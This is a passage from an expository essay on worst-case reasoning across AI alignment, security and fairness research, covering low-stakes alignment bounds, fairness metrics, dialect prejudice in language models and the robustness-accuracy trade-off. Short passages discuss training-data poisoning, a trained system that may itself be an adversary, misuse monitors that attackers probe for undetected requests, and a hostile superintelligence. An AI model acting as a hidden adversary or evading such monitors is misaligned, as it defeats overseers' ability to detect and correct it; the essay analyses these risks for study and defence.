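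The fourth depends on a simple model of progress. Let P be the probability of disaster, and suppose that it follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve as safety work advances. The effect of a little extra work is then proportional to

P × (1 − P),

which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. Work therefore does some 25 times as much good in the middle as at either end. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% should prepare for a world more dangerous than they expect. For a researcher who puts it at 95% the same formula recommends preparing for a safer one, and Shlegeris finds this reasoning in Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, where a character sees little point in making marginal improvements to a project that is almost certain to fail. So this argument supports pessimistic assumptions only for people who are fairly optimistic to begin with. It also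 ignores how many others are already working on each scenario.

Shlegeris illustrates the fifth reason with a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts it. He thinks this unlikely, but suspects there may be 100 equally plausible scenarios. If they were independent and each had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. These figures are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. At 0.01% each, the chance would be about 1%. Shlegeris also passes on a sixth reason from Ryan Greenblatt, that people generally plan too optimistically. This justifies lowering one's expectations, but hardly to the worst possible outcome.

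Mary Phuong reduces the list to a distinction between expecting things to go badly and choosing to work on the cases where they do. Only the first two reasons, and perhaps the sixth, justify telling the public to expect a bad outcome. A researcher who relies on the third or fourth can believe without contradiction that disaster is unlikely.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, describes when good average performance is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Developers can then watch the system, collect new data and retrain it before mistakes add up to anything serious, so they don't need to foresee every unusual input. If conditions change, the system may perform badly for a while, but it will adapt, and its mistakes in the meantime will do little harm.

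His formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before developers can train on the results, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a perfectly aligned one, to be at most about

ρ × k × √T.

Because this bound grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision shrinks over time. With ρ = 1 and k = 100, and ignoring a constant factor, it is 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. If a single decision could destroy everything of value, ρ would be so large that the bound would give no useful guarantee. In a high-stakes setting, developers can't rely on learning from a failure, because they may have no chance to retrain afterwards.

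The bound has been proved only for convex loss functions, which are bowl-shaped, so any local minimum is also a global one. Neural network losses aren't convex, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them. He also assumes that developers have a good objective to train on. OpenAI was able to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, as the low-stakes setting requires, but the training objective had been part of the problem.

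Low stakes in this sense are not always safe. Christiano imagines a world in which every large change must happen in thousands of tiny steps. An AI could still do great damage there if people didn't understand the steps. Whether a decision counts as small also depends on who is judging. Refusing one loan costs a bank almost nothing but may matter a great deal to the applicant.

Christiano divides alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and handling catastrophes, and he chose to start with the low-stakes problem because he could define it precisely. Under this division, researchers need worst-case reasoning for catastrophes, where one failure could be irreversible. The methods they use there include adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause failures and train the model on them.

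### Is machine learning like computer security?

The researcher Quintin Pope thinks Yudkowsky's comparison with security is mistaken. He argues that machine learning systems tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptographic system. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance, join parts of different models, or double a model's size, and the result often works well. Swapping two steps of an encryption protocol would usually produce nonsense or a security hole.

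These examples show less than they seem to, because they concern average performance after changes that weren't designed to cause harm. A network may still work after a random change to its layers but fail on an input designed by an attacker. Pope himself notes that clever users could quickly get ChatGPT to break its rules, though it handled the vast majority of ordinary conversations as OpenAI intended.

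Pope's argument about adversaries is stronger. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer soon blocks almost none, since attackers switch to the ones that work. Training doesn't adapt like attackers do. If a technique produces an AI with good values 99% of the time, using it won't make it less effective the next time, and Pope thinks such a technique would be very close to a full solution. He also doesn't think good values require immunity to every possible input. Torture or starvation could make any human act badly, but decent people try to avoid situations that would corrupt them, and an AI could do the same. Finally, he denies that training a system on an objective usually makes it want to maximise that objective, which undercuts the analogy with AIXI.

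Defenders of the security mindset reply that, although training isn't an adversary, the system it produces might be, so developers must examine their objective and data beforehand as if something clever were going to exploit any mistake. Pope accepts that the mindset would be appropriate once a misaligned AI existed, but he doesn't think this possibility makes today's work on values adversarial. The remaining dispute, which concerns Shlegeris's second argument, is about how often training produces a misaligned system. Pope's 99% would also be less reassuring if many developers each trained powerful systems. After 69 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure would be about 50%. Whether that failure led to a catastrophe would depend on whether people noticed it and could contain it.

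Another objection is that nobody can test imagined failures. In computer security, an expert can demonstrate a break and others can check it. Pope says that alignment researchers mostly lack such clear signals, and that everyone disagrees about what a given result or argument means. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) similarly complain that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The three were answering critics who had told them that their own work would destroy the world, so they are not neutral, but the complaint is fair. People may also remember predictions selectively, so that someone who warns of 100 failures gets credit for the few that occur and little blame for the rest.

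Arbital's answer is to make proposals mathematical. AIXI's definition was exact, so when Hay pointed out its flaw, nobody could reply that the definition meant something else. This works for formal models, but it doesn't show that real systems resemble them. The history of MD5, a widely used method for computing digital fingerprints of files, is a better reason to take some untested failures seriously. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in MD5 in 1996, practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it as late as 2020. Waiting for a demonstration would have left little time for a slow replacement. However, MD5's weaknesses were specific and could be checked, so the example supports acting early on identified flaws more than acting on any scenario someone can imagine.

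Worst-case assumptions can also make a problem impossible. No learning method predicts well in every conceivable world, because for any method there is a world in which the future contradicts what it has learned. Researchers can instead assume the worst about one thing at a time, or ask for less than perfect prediction. They might require, for instance, that a robot never deliberately kill anyone, whatever its inputs, though it isn't yet clear that even this is achievable.

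### A theorist's middle position

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Boaz Barak (2025) wants AI systems to comply reasonably with written specifications, even when adversaries supply part of the input, with as many "nines" of reliability as the stakes require. Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard who has also worked at OpenAI, comes from the tradition of worst-case proofs, but he doesn't ask for a proof of safety. He says nobody yet knows how to build such systems. He compares the goal to commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines.

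That target is a failure rate, so it belongs partly to average-case reasoning. But by the rule of three, showing a rate that low would take about 48 million flights without a fatal accident. Airlines reached that rate over decades, in part by investigating crashes, which worked because the rest of the industry survives a crash and can learn from it. Barak doubts that AI developers have 50 years, and they face many more kinds of failure than an airline does.

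He therefore favours several imperfect layers of protection, with more weight on detecting misuse than on refusing it. An attacker who faces only refusals can keep trying until one request succeeds, but monitoring could catch them on any attempt. If each request had an independent 1% chance of raising an alarm, someone who needed 300 requests would escape detection about 5% of the time. A skilled attacker would look for requests that never raise the alarm, so the monitor must also withstand deliberate attack. Detection also comes too late if the first successful request is enough to do the damage.

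Barak disagrees most sharply with Yudkowsky about the consequences of a single failure. He thinks humanity could survive a superintelligent AI with bad aims, because the harm it could do would depend on its power relative to others. North Korea's weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today other states contain it. On this view, the worst AI does not determine the worst outcome for the world if well-behaved systems have more resources. Barak grants that a lone hostile superintelligence would be fatal. His argument is also weaker if the other systems share the hostile AI's flaw, which is a real possibility when developers train them with similar methods and data.

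## The case for asking who is harmed

Even a system that no attacker could use to cause a disaster would make ordinary errors that affect particular people. Fairness researchers consider an error rate incomplete until they know whom the errors affect, mainly because the same error can harm one person much more than another, especially if only one of them has the power to get it corrected.

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 5% of eligible applicants in each of two groups. In group A, most people have the time and advice they need to appeal, and 90% of those wrongly refused get the decision reversed. In group B, only 40% do. The rates of lasting error are then

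5% × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5% in A, and 5% × (1 − 0.4) = 3% in B.

The office's error rates are equal across groups, but an eligible person in group B is six times as likely to end up without the benefit. A designer could account for this difference by giving a higher loss to errors that people can't undo, instead of the usual loss of 1 for every error.

Court records suggest how unequal the power to contest a decision can be. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015) quotes figures from the legal scholar Minna Kotkin on a sample of US rulings made without a full trial. Employers won 73% of employment discrimination cases in general, but 96% of cases with multiple claims. Some of that difference may arise because people with weak cases add more claims.

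### Intersectionality

In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can suffer harms that remain hidden when each group is examined separately, an idea known as intersectionality. One of her main examples is *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged a rule that the most recently hired workers would be laid off first.

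The facts come from the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Before 1970 the company's St. Louis plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. By late 1973 it employed 155, out of about 8,500 workers, and had hired most of them that year. When a recession came in January 1974, the plant laid off about a quarter of its workforce, including every Black woman except the janitor.

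The trial court let the women allege race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", so they could not sue as Black women. It rejected the sex claim partly because General Motors had hired women before 1964. Crenshaw points out that those women were white. The court wanted the race claim joined to another case against the company. The appeal court did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning, but it upheld part of the result on other grounds.

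Crenshaw concluded that the law protected Black women only as far as their experiences matched those of white women or Black men. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars may hit a person from any direction, or from several at once. She argued that Black women sometimes face discrimination similar to that faced by white women or Black men, sometimes both kinds together, and sometimes a kind that neither group faces.

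The same thing can happen in figures that look perfectly balanced. In this invented example, an employer makes offers to half of 880 applicants.

| Offers | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 288 of 600 (48%) | 72 of 120 (60%) | 360 of 720 (50%) |
| Black | 72 of 120 (60%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| Both races | 360 of 720 (50%) | 80 of 160 (50%) | 440 of 880 (50%) |

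An auditor who compared offer rates only by race or only by sex would find no difference, even though only 20% of Black women got an offer. Black men got enough offers to raise the overall rate for Black applicants to that of white applicants, and white women likewise raised the rate for women to that of men. The figures at General Motors were much less balanced because the company, by its own admission, had kept women out of most assembly-line work until May 1970.

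Looking at smaller groups also weakens the evidence. If only five Black women had applied and one had received an offer, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad about 19% of the time, even with a true offer rate of 50%. Crenshaw describes this problem in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, where the court would not let the plaintiff represent all women or all Black workers, so she had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. Black women were only two promotions short of the expected number, and the court declined to infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

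### What fairness metrics compare

Engineers have turned ideas of group fairness into formulas. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the system makes a favourable decision and Y = 1 mean that the person really qualifies, and let A be the person's group.

Demographic parity requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.

Equalized odds requires that

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

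Demographic parity compares the share of each group that gets a favourable decision, regardless of who qualifies. Equalized odds compares that share separately among qualified and unqualified people. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, compares it only among the qualified.

Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A qualify for a loan, and 20 of 100 in group B. A system that makes no mistakes satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity, because it approves 50% of A and 20% of B. To satisfy demographic parity, it would have to refuse qualified people in A or approve unqualified people in B.

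Equalized odds is therefore the better test if the record of who qualifies is accurate, but past discrimination may have distorted that record. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) mentions health systems that used the past cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Patients with poor access to care had cost less, so the systems underestimated their needs. Equalizing the errors in predicting cost would not have corrected this. Demographic parity doesn't depend on the record, but a lender could satisfy it by refusing everyone.

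### Gap, floor and prior disadvantage

Both definitions concern the gap between groups, which people often confuse with how badly the worst-off group does. In the earlier public agency example, system Z had no gap, but the worst-off group did better under system Y.

Neither figure shows whether group B was already disadvantaged. If its members are poor tenants and the errors cost them housing, a high error rate adds to existing hardship. If they are wealthy investors whose bank will correct a mistake after one phone call, the same error rate matters less. Mittelstadt and colleagues call a group "disadvantaged" when a system performs worse for it, and "historically disadvantaged" when they mean its position in society. The two often coincide, but an engineer can't establish the second from a table of errors.

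### Dialect prejudice in language models

Some of the best-known evidence of unfairness in language models concerns a historically disadvantaged group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared how models judged speakers of African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and speakers of standard American English. They put text in one of the dialects into a prompt about its speaker, then measured the probability that the model gave to words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". In one version of the test, the paired texts had the same meaning. None of the prompts mentioned race.

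Across 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the words associated with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that experimenters had recorded among people since 1933. Hofmann and colleagues also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

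These trials were artificial and the models are now old. The study's more lasting contribution was to show that standard safety training could hide the problem. Models trained on human feedback gave only positive descriptions when asked directly about African Americans, but this training had no clear effect on the prejudice triggered by dialect, which was stronger in larger models. A developer who tested only for open racism would have concluded that the models were becoming less racist.

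Dialect prejudice persists in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about matched texts. When a text was put into African American English, the share of "yes" answers fell by an average of 77 percentage points on whether the text sounded professional and about 30 points on whether its writer was hireable. All 19 models showed both gaps in the same direction. "Professional" may partly mean "written in standard English", which would explain some of the first gap, but it is a poor justification for the gap in hireability.

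The size of these effects may not carry over to ordinary writing. Törnberg used only 15 pairs of texts for these questions and added the dialect's features systematically. Hofmann and colleagues had found that a higher density of such features produces stronger stereotypes.

The same 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the form of bias that auditors check most often. This fits the earlier finding that models are more careful about race when it is named explicitly. Naming a dialect doesn't seem to have that effect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini on choices such as which of two people should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring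 farmworkers. The models were biased against dialect writers, and labelling a writer as a dialect user increased the bias.

Disparities can also depend on how a model is used. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet alone, but generally grew when they saw both together, as they might when ranking job applicants. The increase was less consistent in other versions of one of the models. The researchers then trained one model to give both tweets in a pair the same scores, but this didn't reliably reduce the disparity in side-by-side ratings, which fell on four traits and rose on eight.

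Other recent results are weaker or mixed. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that ten open models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with negative words about tenants, neighbours and roommates. But the effects were only modestly larger than those from trivial differences, such as liking red instead of blue. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely. Part of what they measured may therefore be the models' difficulty with unfamiliar text. They also measured word probabilities, not housing decisions.

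Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found an advantage for dialect users. The two models they tested refused more requests from users who said they were Black, but almost none when the instruction was in African American English. The answers to dialect users were also slightly closer to a reference text, though less filtered for negative content. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a milder problem. All six models tested favored standard English when continuing a text, even when the user had written in the dialect.

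The evidence that models penalize nonstandard English is strongest where they judge the writer, as in hiring. People are also least able to object in these cases, because a rejected applicant never sees how the model would have rated the same content in standard English.

### The levelling-down objection

A change can also improve a fairness metric while hurting some people and helping nobody. Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it is common in machine learning. Their example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. The following figures are invented, with 100 future cancer patients in each group.

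| Version | Cases found, white patients | Cases found, Black patients | Gap | Cases missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Improved for Black patients | 90 | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Equalized | 80 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

Engineers get from the first version to the second by treating more doubtful cases among Black patients as high risk. This finds ten more cancers but causes some false alarms. If going further would cause too many false alarms, the engineers can still close the gap by marking some white patients as low risk. This third version misses ten more cancers among white patients and benefits no Black patients. A report that gave only the gap would present the third version as the best, although it misses as many cancers as the first.

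Engineers who equalize rates between groups can make a system worse for one of them without intending to. Many systems would have equal rates, and engineers usually choose the most accurate. Equalizing loses the least accuracy when it changes the decisions the system is least confident about, and some of those are in the group it serves better. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, the methods raised rates for the worse-served group and lowered them for the better-served one. They concede that this doesn't prove the losses were unnecessary. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap by finding fewer true cases in every group.

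Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum performance floors instead. An engineer would require that

the share of true cases found in group g ≥ r, for every group g.

With r at 80%, the second version of the cancer system passes, and nobody has a reason to make it worse for white patients. Choosing r is difficult. At 70% even the original passes, and at 85% no available version does, so the hospital would need better data or a different system. In a test on census data, researchers used a floor to raise women's rate of favourable predictions to match men's without lowering the men's, though overall accuracy fell more than with the usual method. A higher rate also benefits people only if they want the decision in question, and approving more loans that borrowers can't repay would not help them.

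Some people defend levelling down. Strict egalitarians, who value equality for its own sake, would see the third version as better in at least one respect. But most egalitarians also care about welfare, so they can agree that it is worse overall.

A more practical defence applies to things people compete for, such as jobs, where reducing one group's unfair advantage improves everyone else's chances. Finding one patient's cancer doesn't normally prevent a system from finding another's, but it might if the hospital could afford only a fixed number of follow-up scans. Each scan taken from a white patient could then go to a Black patient, so the change would be a transfer rather than a pure loss.

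People can withdraw a benefit from everyone for very different reasons. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its swimming pools, the city closed them. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. A developer could likewise withhold a system that works well for its main customers until it works for others too. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this as a possible justification for levelling down, but think it rarely applies because most levelling down in machine learning is accidental.

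### Institutions around the system

Some critics think metrics draw attention away from the institutions that use a system, and performance floors don't address that concern. An engineer who adjusts a model to satisfy a metric usually works with fixed data and resources. As Mittelstadt and colleagues point out, this leaves out remedies such as paying for more cancer screening. It also leaves out what happens after an error, so the same error rates can lead to very different harms. A false match in facial recognition may lead to an arrest if the police are using it, while a missed match may put someone at risk of deportation if the system monitors compliance with visa rules.

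In the General Motors case, the layoff rule treated any two workers with the same hiring date alike, so a test that compared such workers would have found no gap. The harm came from earlier hiring decisions, whose effects the rule carried forward. Crenshaw objects that discrimination law tends to make minor adjustments within an existing hierarchy, and a metric applied only to the layoff rule would have the same limitation.

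This is a good reason to examine more than the system, but counting is still necessary. Critics of institutions have to show that a particular institution causes harm, and the plaintiff in *Moore* lost partly because she had too little numerical evidence to do so. In *DeGraffenreid*, the pattern was clear from the hiring and layoff counts for Black women, taken together.

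## Three meanings of "worst case"

Fairness researchers, security researchers and people who study catastrophes mean different things by "worst case". Fairness researchers look for the group of people with the worst results, security researchers for the change to an input that produces the worst result, and people who study catastrophes for the worst way that events could unfold. A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by the others.

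### Three formulas

Small changes to an image, too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers in adversarial robustness try to build models that resist such changes. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write their goal as a low expected adversarial loss:

E[the maximum, over all δ in Δ, of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

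As before, f is the system, x the input, y the correct output, ℓ the loss and P the distribution of cases. The change to the input is δ, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. In image research, Δ often contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The attacker picks the worst change for each image separately, and the formula then averages over images. Taking the maximum over images as well would give engineers little information, because a single image on which the attack succeeded would determine the result.

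Fairness researchers reverse the order. They average within each group and then take the maximum over groups:

the maximum, over all g in G, of E[ℓ(f(x), y) | g].

G is again the list of groups, and the expectation is the average loss in group g.

The adversarial and group formulas are both cases of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), or training against the worst distribution in a chosen set. In both, an opponent chooses the distribution. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) note in *From Fragile to Certified* that if the opponent may move every example by up to a fixed distance, the worst expected loss is exactly the adversarial formula. If the opponent may instead choose any mix of the groups in G, the worst mix puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, which gives the group formula.

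Researchers who study catastrophic risk usually have no such data to average over. Nobody can release the same powerful system 10,000 times and count the disasters. One approach is to look for the worst plausible scenario:

the maximum, over all s in S, of H(f, s),

where S is the set of scenarios that analysts consider plausible and H(f, s) is the harm that system f would do in scenario s. Another is to estimate the probability that the harm passes some threshold:

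P(H(f) ≥ h),

where H(f) is the harm the system will eventually do, which nobody knows in advance, and h is the threshold, such as 5,000 deaths. The probability P expresses a judgement based on evidence and argument, since there is no observed frequency to use.

These two approaches can favour different safeguards. Suppose there are two dangerous scenarios that cannot both happen: a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of a million. The worst harm is a million deaths, and the probability of more than 5,000 deaths is 1.1%. Limiting the larger disaster to 10,000 deaths would cut the worst harm by 99% but leave the probability at 1.1%. Halving the chance of each scenario would halve that probability but leave the worst harm at a million deaths. The worst harm also depends heavily on which scenarios count as plausible. Analysts who dismissed the 0.1% scenario would put it at 10,000 deaths.

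Developers estimate worst-case misuse by trying to bring out a model's most dangerous abilities, as a skilled attacker might, and comparing the results with a danger threshold and with other available models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI planned to make public. The model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" threshold for biology and cybersecurity, and this contributed to the decision to release it. The threshold is based on what a model can do, which is only a proxy for the harm people would do with it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls for tests of a "reasonable range" of what a malicious party could do, so testers may miss the true worst case.

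### What each formula leaves out

A system can withstand attacks well on average and still be easy to attack for one group. If a face recognition system withstands attacks on 95% of people in a group of 900 and 40% in a group of 100, it withstands attacks on 89.5% of people overall.

A classifier can also be equally accurate on two groups but less robust on one of them. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two groups of data points, circles and crosses. One classifier labels every point correctly, but 70% of the circles and only 30% of the crosses lie so close to its decision boundary that a small change is enough to get them misclassified. A second classifier also labels every point correctly, and 30% of each group lie that close to its boundary. Both have a worst-group accuracy of 100% on unaltered data, so the group formula gives them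 the same score.

Reporting only the gap between groups loses still more information. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed vision-language models photographs of faces and asked high-stakes questions about the people in them. The weakest model drew a conclusion from the face on 99% of the questions that can't be answered from a photograph. Khazaie and colleagues point out that a small gap may mean that a model treats every group unsafely. The group formula would show this if the loss counted unsupported conclusions as errors.

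A model could score well on both the adversarial and group formulas and still be capable of catastrophe, because both usually measure how often or how badly outputs are wrong. For example, a model might give accurate chemistry advice to every group, even when questions are slightly changed, and that advice could help someone make a weapon. The catastrophe formulas don't count ordinary errors, such as wrongly refusing someone benefits.

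### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) gives engineers a measure between the average and the maximum. It is the mean loss over the worst share of outcomes, and they choose the share. If ten equally likely cases have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average is 1.7, the maximum is 10, and the CVaR for the worst 20% is 6.5.

| Share of cases | Losses included | Mean loss |
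|---|---|---|
| All | all ten | 1.7 |
| Worst half | 1, 1, 2, 3, 10 | 3.4 |
| Worst fifth | 3, 10 | 6.5 |
| Worst tenth | 10 | 10 |

Chen, Shi and Soh (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, give the general formula:

CVaR(Z) = the minimum, over all t, of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)] / (1 − α).

Z is the loss, t is a cutoff and 1 − α is the share of cases to include, so α is 0.8 for the worst fifth. If the cutoff is 3, only the loss of 10 exceeds it. The excess is 7, or 0.7 when averaged over the ten cases, so the formula gives 3 + 0.7/0.2 = 6.5. Cutoffs of 0 and 5 give 8.5 and 7.5, and no cutoff gives less than 6.5. The formula is convenient for training because a computer can adjust the cutoff and the model together.

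CVaR also describes an opponent who chooses the distribution. Chen and colleagues show that the mean of the worst two of these ten losses equals the highest expected loss an opponent can cause by reweighting the cases, if no case can get more than half the weight. So no group containing at least a fifth of the cases can have a mean loss above 6.5, even if nobody has labelled that group. A smaller group can, since one person alone has a loss of 10.

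This measure is useful only if the losses reflect how bad each outcome is. Systems X, Y and Z in the earlier public agency example made 29, 41 and 60 errors in 1,000 ordinary requests. If each error counts as a loss of 1, the mean losses over their worst tenths are 0.29, 0.41 and 0.60, which rank the systems in the same order as the plain average. Over the worst 1%, the mean is 1 for all three systems. CVaR also doesn't help with a disaster that is missing from the data.

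In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose a similar compromise for adversarial robustness. They train models to withstand most of the changes in Δ instead of all of them, which takes considerably less computation than full adversarial training. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, the method needs no more training examples than ordinary training, whereas protection against every change can require arbitrarily many. The compromise works better against random noise than against an attacker who can search for the changes the model doesn't withstand.

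### The cost in accuracy

The usual way to make a model robust is adversarial training. At each step, engineers search for the change to each training image that most increases the loss, then adjust the model to do better on the changed images. This takes more computation than ordinary training and often makes the model less accurate on unaltered images.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. In their simplified task, one feature of the input points to the right answer 95% of the time, and an attacker can't reverse it. Many other features are individually almost useless but together give more than 99% accuracy, and an attacker can reverse them all with small changes. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is e, its accuracy under attack is at most

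(0.95 / 0.05) × e = 19e.

A classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack. One that relies only on the dependable feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. This conflict comes from the task itself, so more training data wouldn't remove it.

Their experiments showed a similar conflict on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Adversarial training against changes of up to 8 steps raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. But with very few training images, adversarial training sometimes improved ordinary accuracy.

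Robust models have improved greatly since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of them, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary models. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of images under attack with the same limit of 8 steps. Its accuracy on unaltered images is higher than that of the ordinary model Tsipras and colleagues trained, but ordinary models have improved too, and the best now reach 99.5%.

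How much accuracy robust models still lose depends on which ordinary models they are compared with. They were on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design, depending on the test. Part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, they were on average 3.5 to 17.5 points less accurate, or 4 to 14 points when only exact matches were counted. Two robust models slightly outperformed their ordinary counterparts. Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources, so differences in training methods may account for some of the gap. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between robustness and accuracy as hard to handle.

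### The effect on groups

Adversarial training can also affect some classes of image much more than others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that on unaltered CIFAR-10 images it raised the error rate from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Under attack, the normally trained model got every image wrong, and adversarial training cut the error rate to 34.3% for cars but only to 82.7% for cats. The data set has equal numbers of each class, so a shortage of cat images can't explain the difference.

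Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes of points, one more spread out and so harder to classify. Training against attacks moves the decision boundary towards the harder class, which increases errors on that class and reduces them on the easier one.

Whether this counts as growing inequality depends on the measure. The gap in ordinary error between cats and cars tripled, from 9.5 to 28.7 points, but errors on cats were about six times as common as errors on cars both before and after. Under attack, the gap grew from zero to 48 points even though error fell on both classes.

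More recent evidence is ambiguous in the same way. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculates how large a change to an image each of 22 robust models is guaranteed to withstand, on average, for each class. It reports that more robust models tend to have larger gaps between their strongest and weakest classes. However, the Gini coefficients in its full results, which measure inequality relative to the average, suggest the opposite. Of the 17 models tested on CIFAR-10, the five with the highest average robustness have the five lowest Gini coefficients and the five highest scores for their weakest class. As with the DollarStreet photographs, the gap alone makes weak models look fair. On ImageNet, the two models with a score of zero for some class were the two least robust overall.

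Nanda and colleagues found similar differences between social groups. They tested several common networks trained to predict a person's age group from a photograph. They consider this task flawed and used it only as a demonstration. Predictions for photographs labelled "Black" tended to be less robust across the models, and predictions for those labelled "Asian" more robust. The researchers had to estimate the distances to the decision boundary, so they checked their methods on a simple model for which the distances can be calculated exactly. Estimates based on attacks got the direction of the difference right for 125 of 151 groups, and another method did so for 101.

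Fairness constraints may make a model easier to attack. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) argues that they move the decision boundary closer to people's data on average, so a smaller change to the data can alter the result.

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested whether engineers can pursue both aims at once. Their models predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The models didn't use the person's sex, but the researchers used it to compare results for men and women. The attacks altered numerical entries such as age and working hours. The table gives average results for their small neural network. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for everyone else. A negative number in the last column means that the model recognised a larger share of high-earning women than of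 high-earning men.

| Training | Balanced accuracy, no attack | Balanced accuracy, under attack | Men's lead in "high earner" predictions, under attack | Men's lead among real high earners, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Adversarial, with a limit on the gap | 74.3% | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

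Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one point here. It also stopped the attack from widening the gap between men and women, but it barely changed the gap of more than 18 points that existed without any attack. Limiting the gap during training halved it and lowered accuracy by about three points. The attack overturned 3.0% of the robust model's correct answers with the limit and 3.3% without it, so the limit didn't make the model noticeably easier to attack. This is some evidence against a general conflict between fairness and robustness, though it comes from small models, one data set and three runs per setting.

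The limit created a conflict between two definitions of fairness. It brought the model closer to demographic parity, but the equal opportunity gap, measured here among the real high earners, went from 9.9 points in favour of men to 9.8 points in favour of women. Rivas and Frank prove that a model can satisfy demographic parity perfectly and still have an equal opportunity gap of any size up to 100 points in either direction.

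## Optimization pressure and structural disadvantage as reasons to study the worst case

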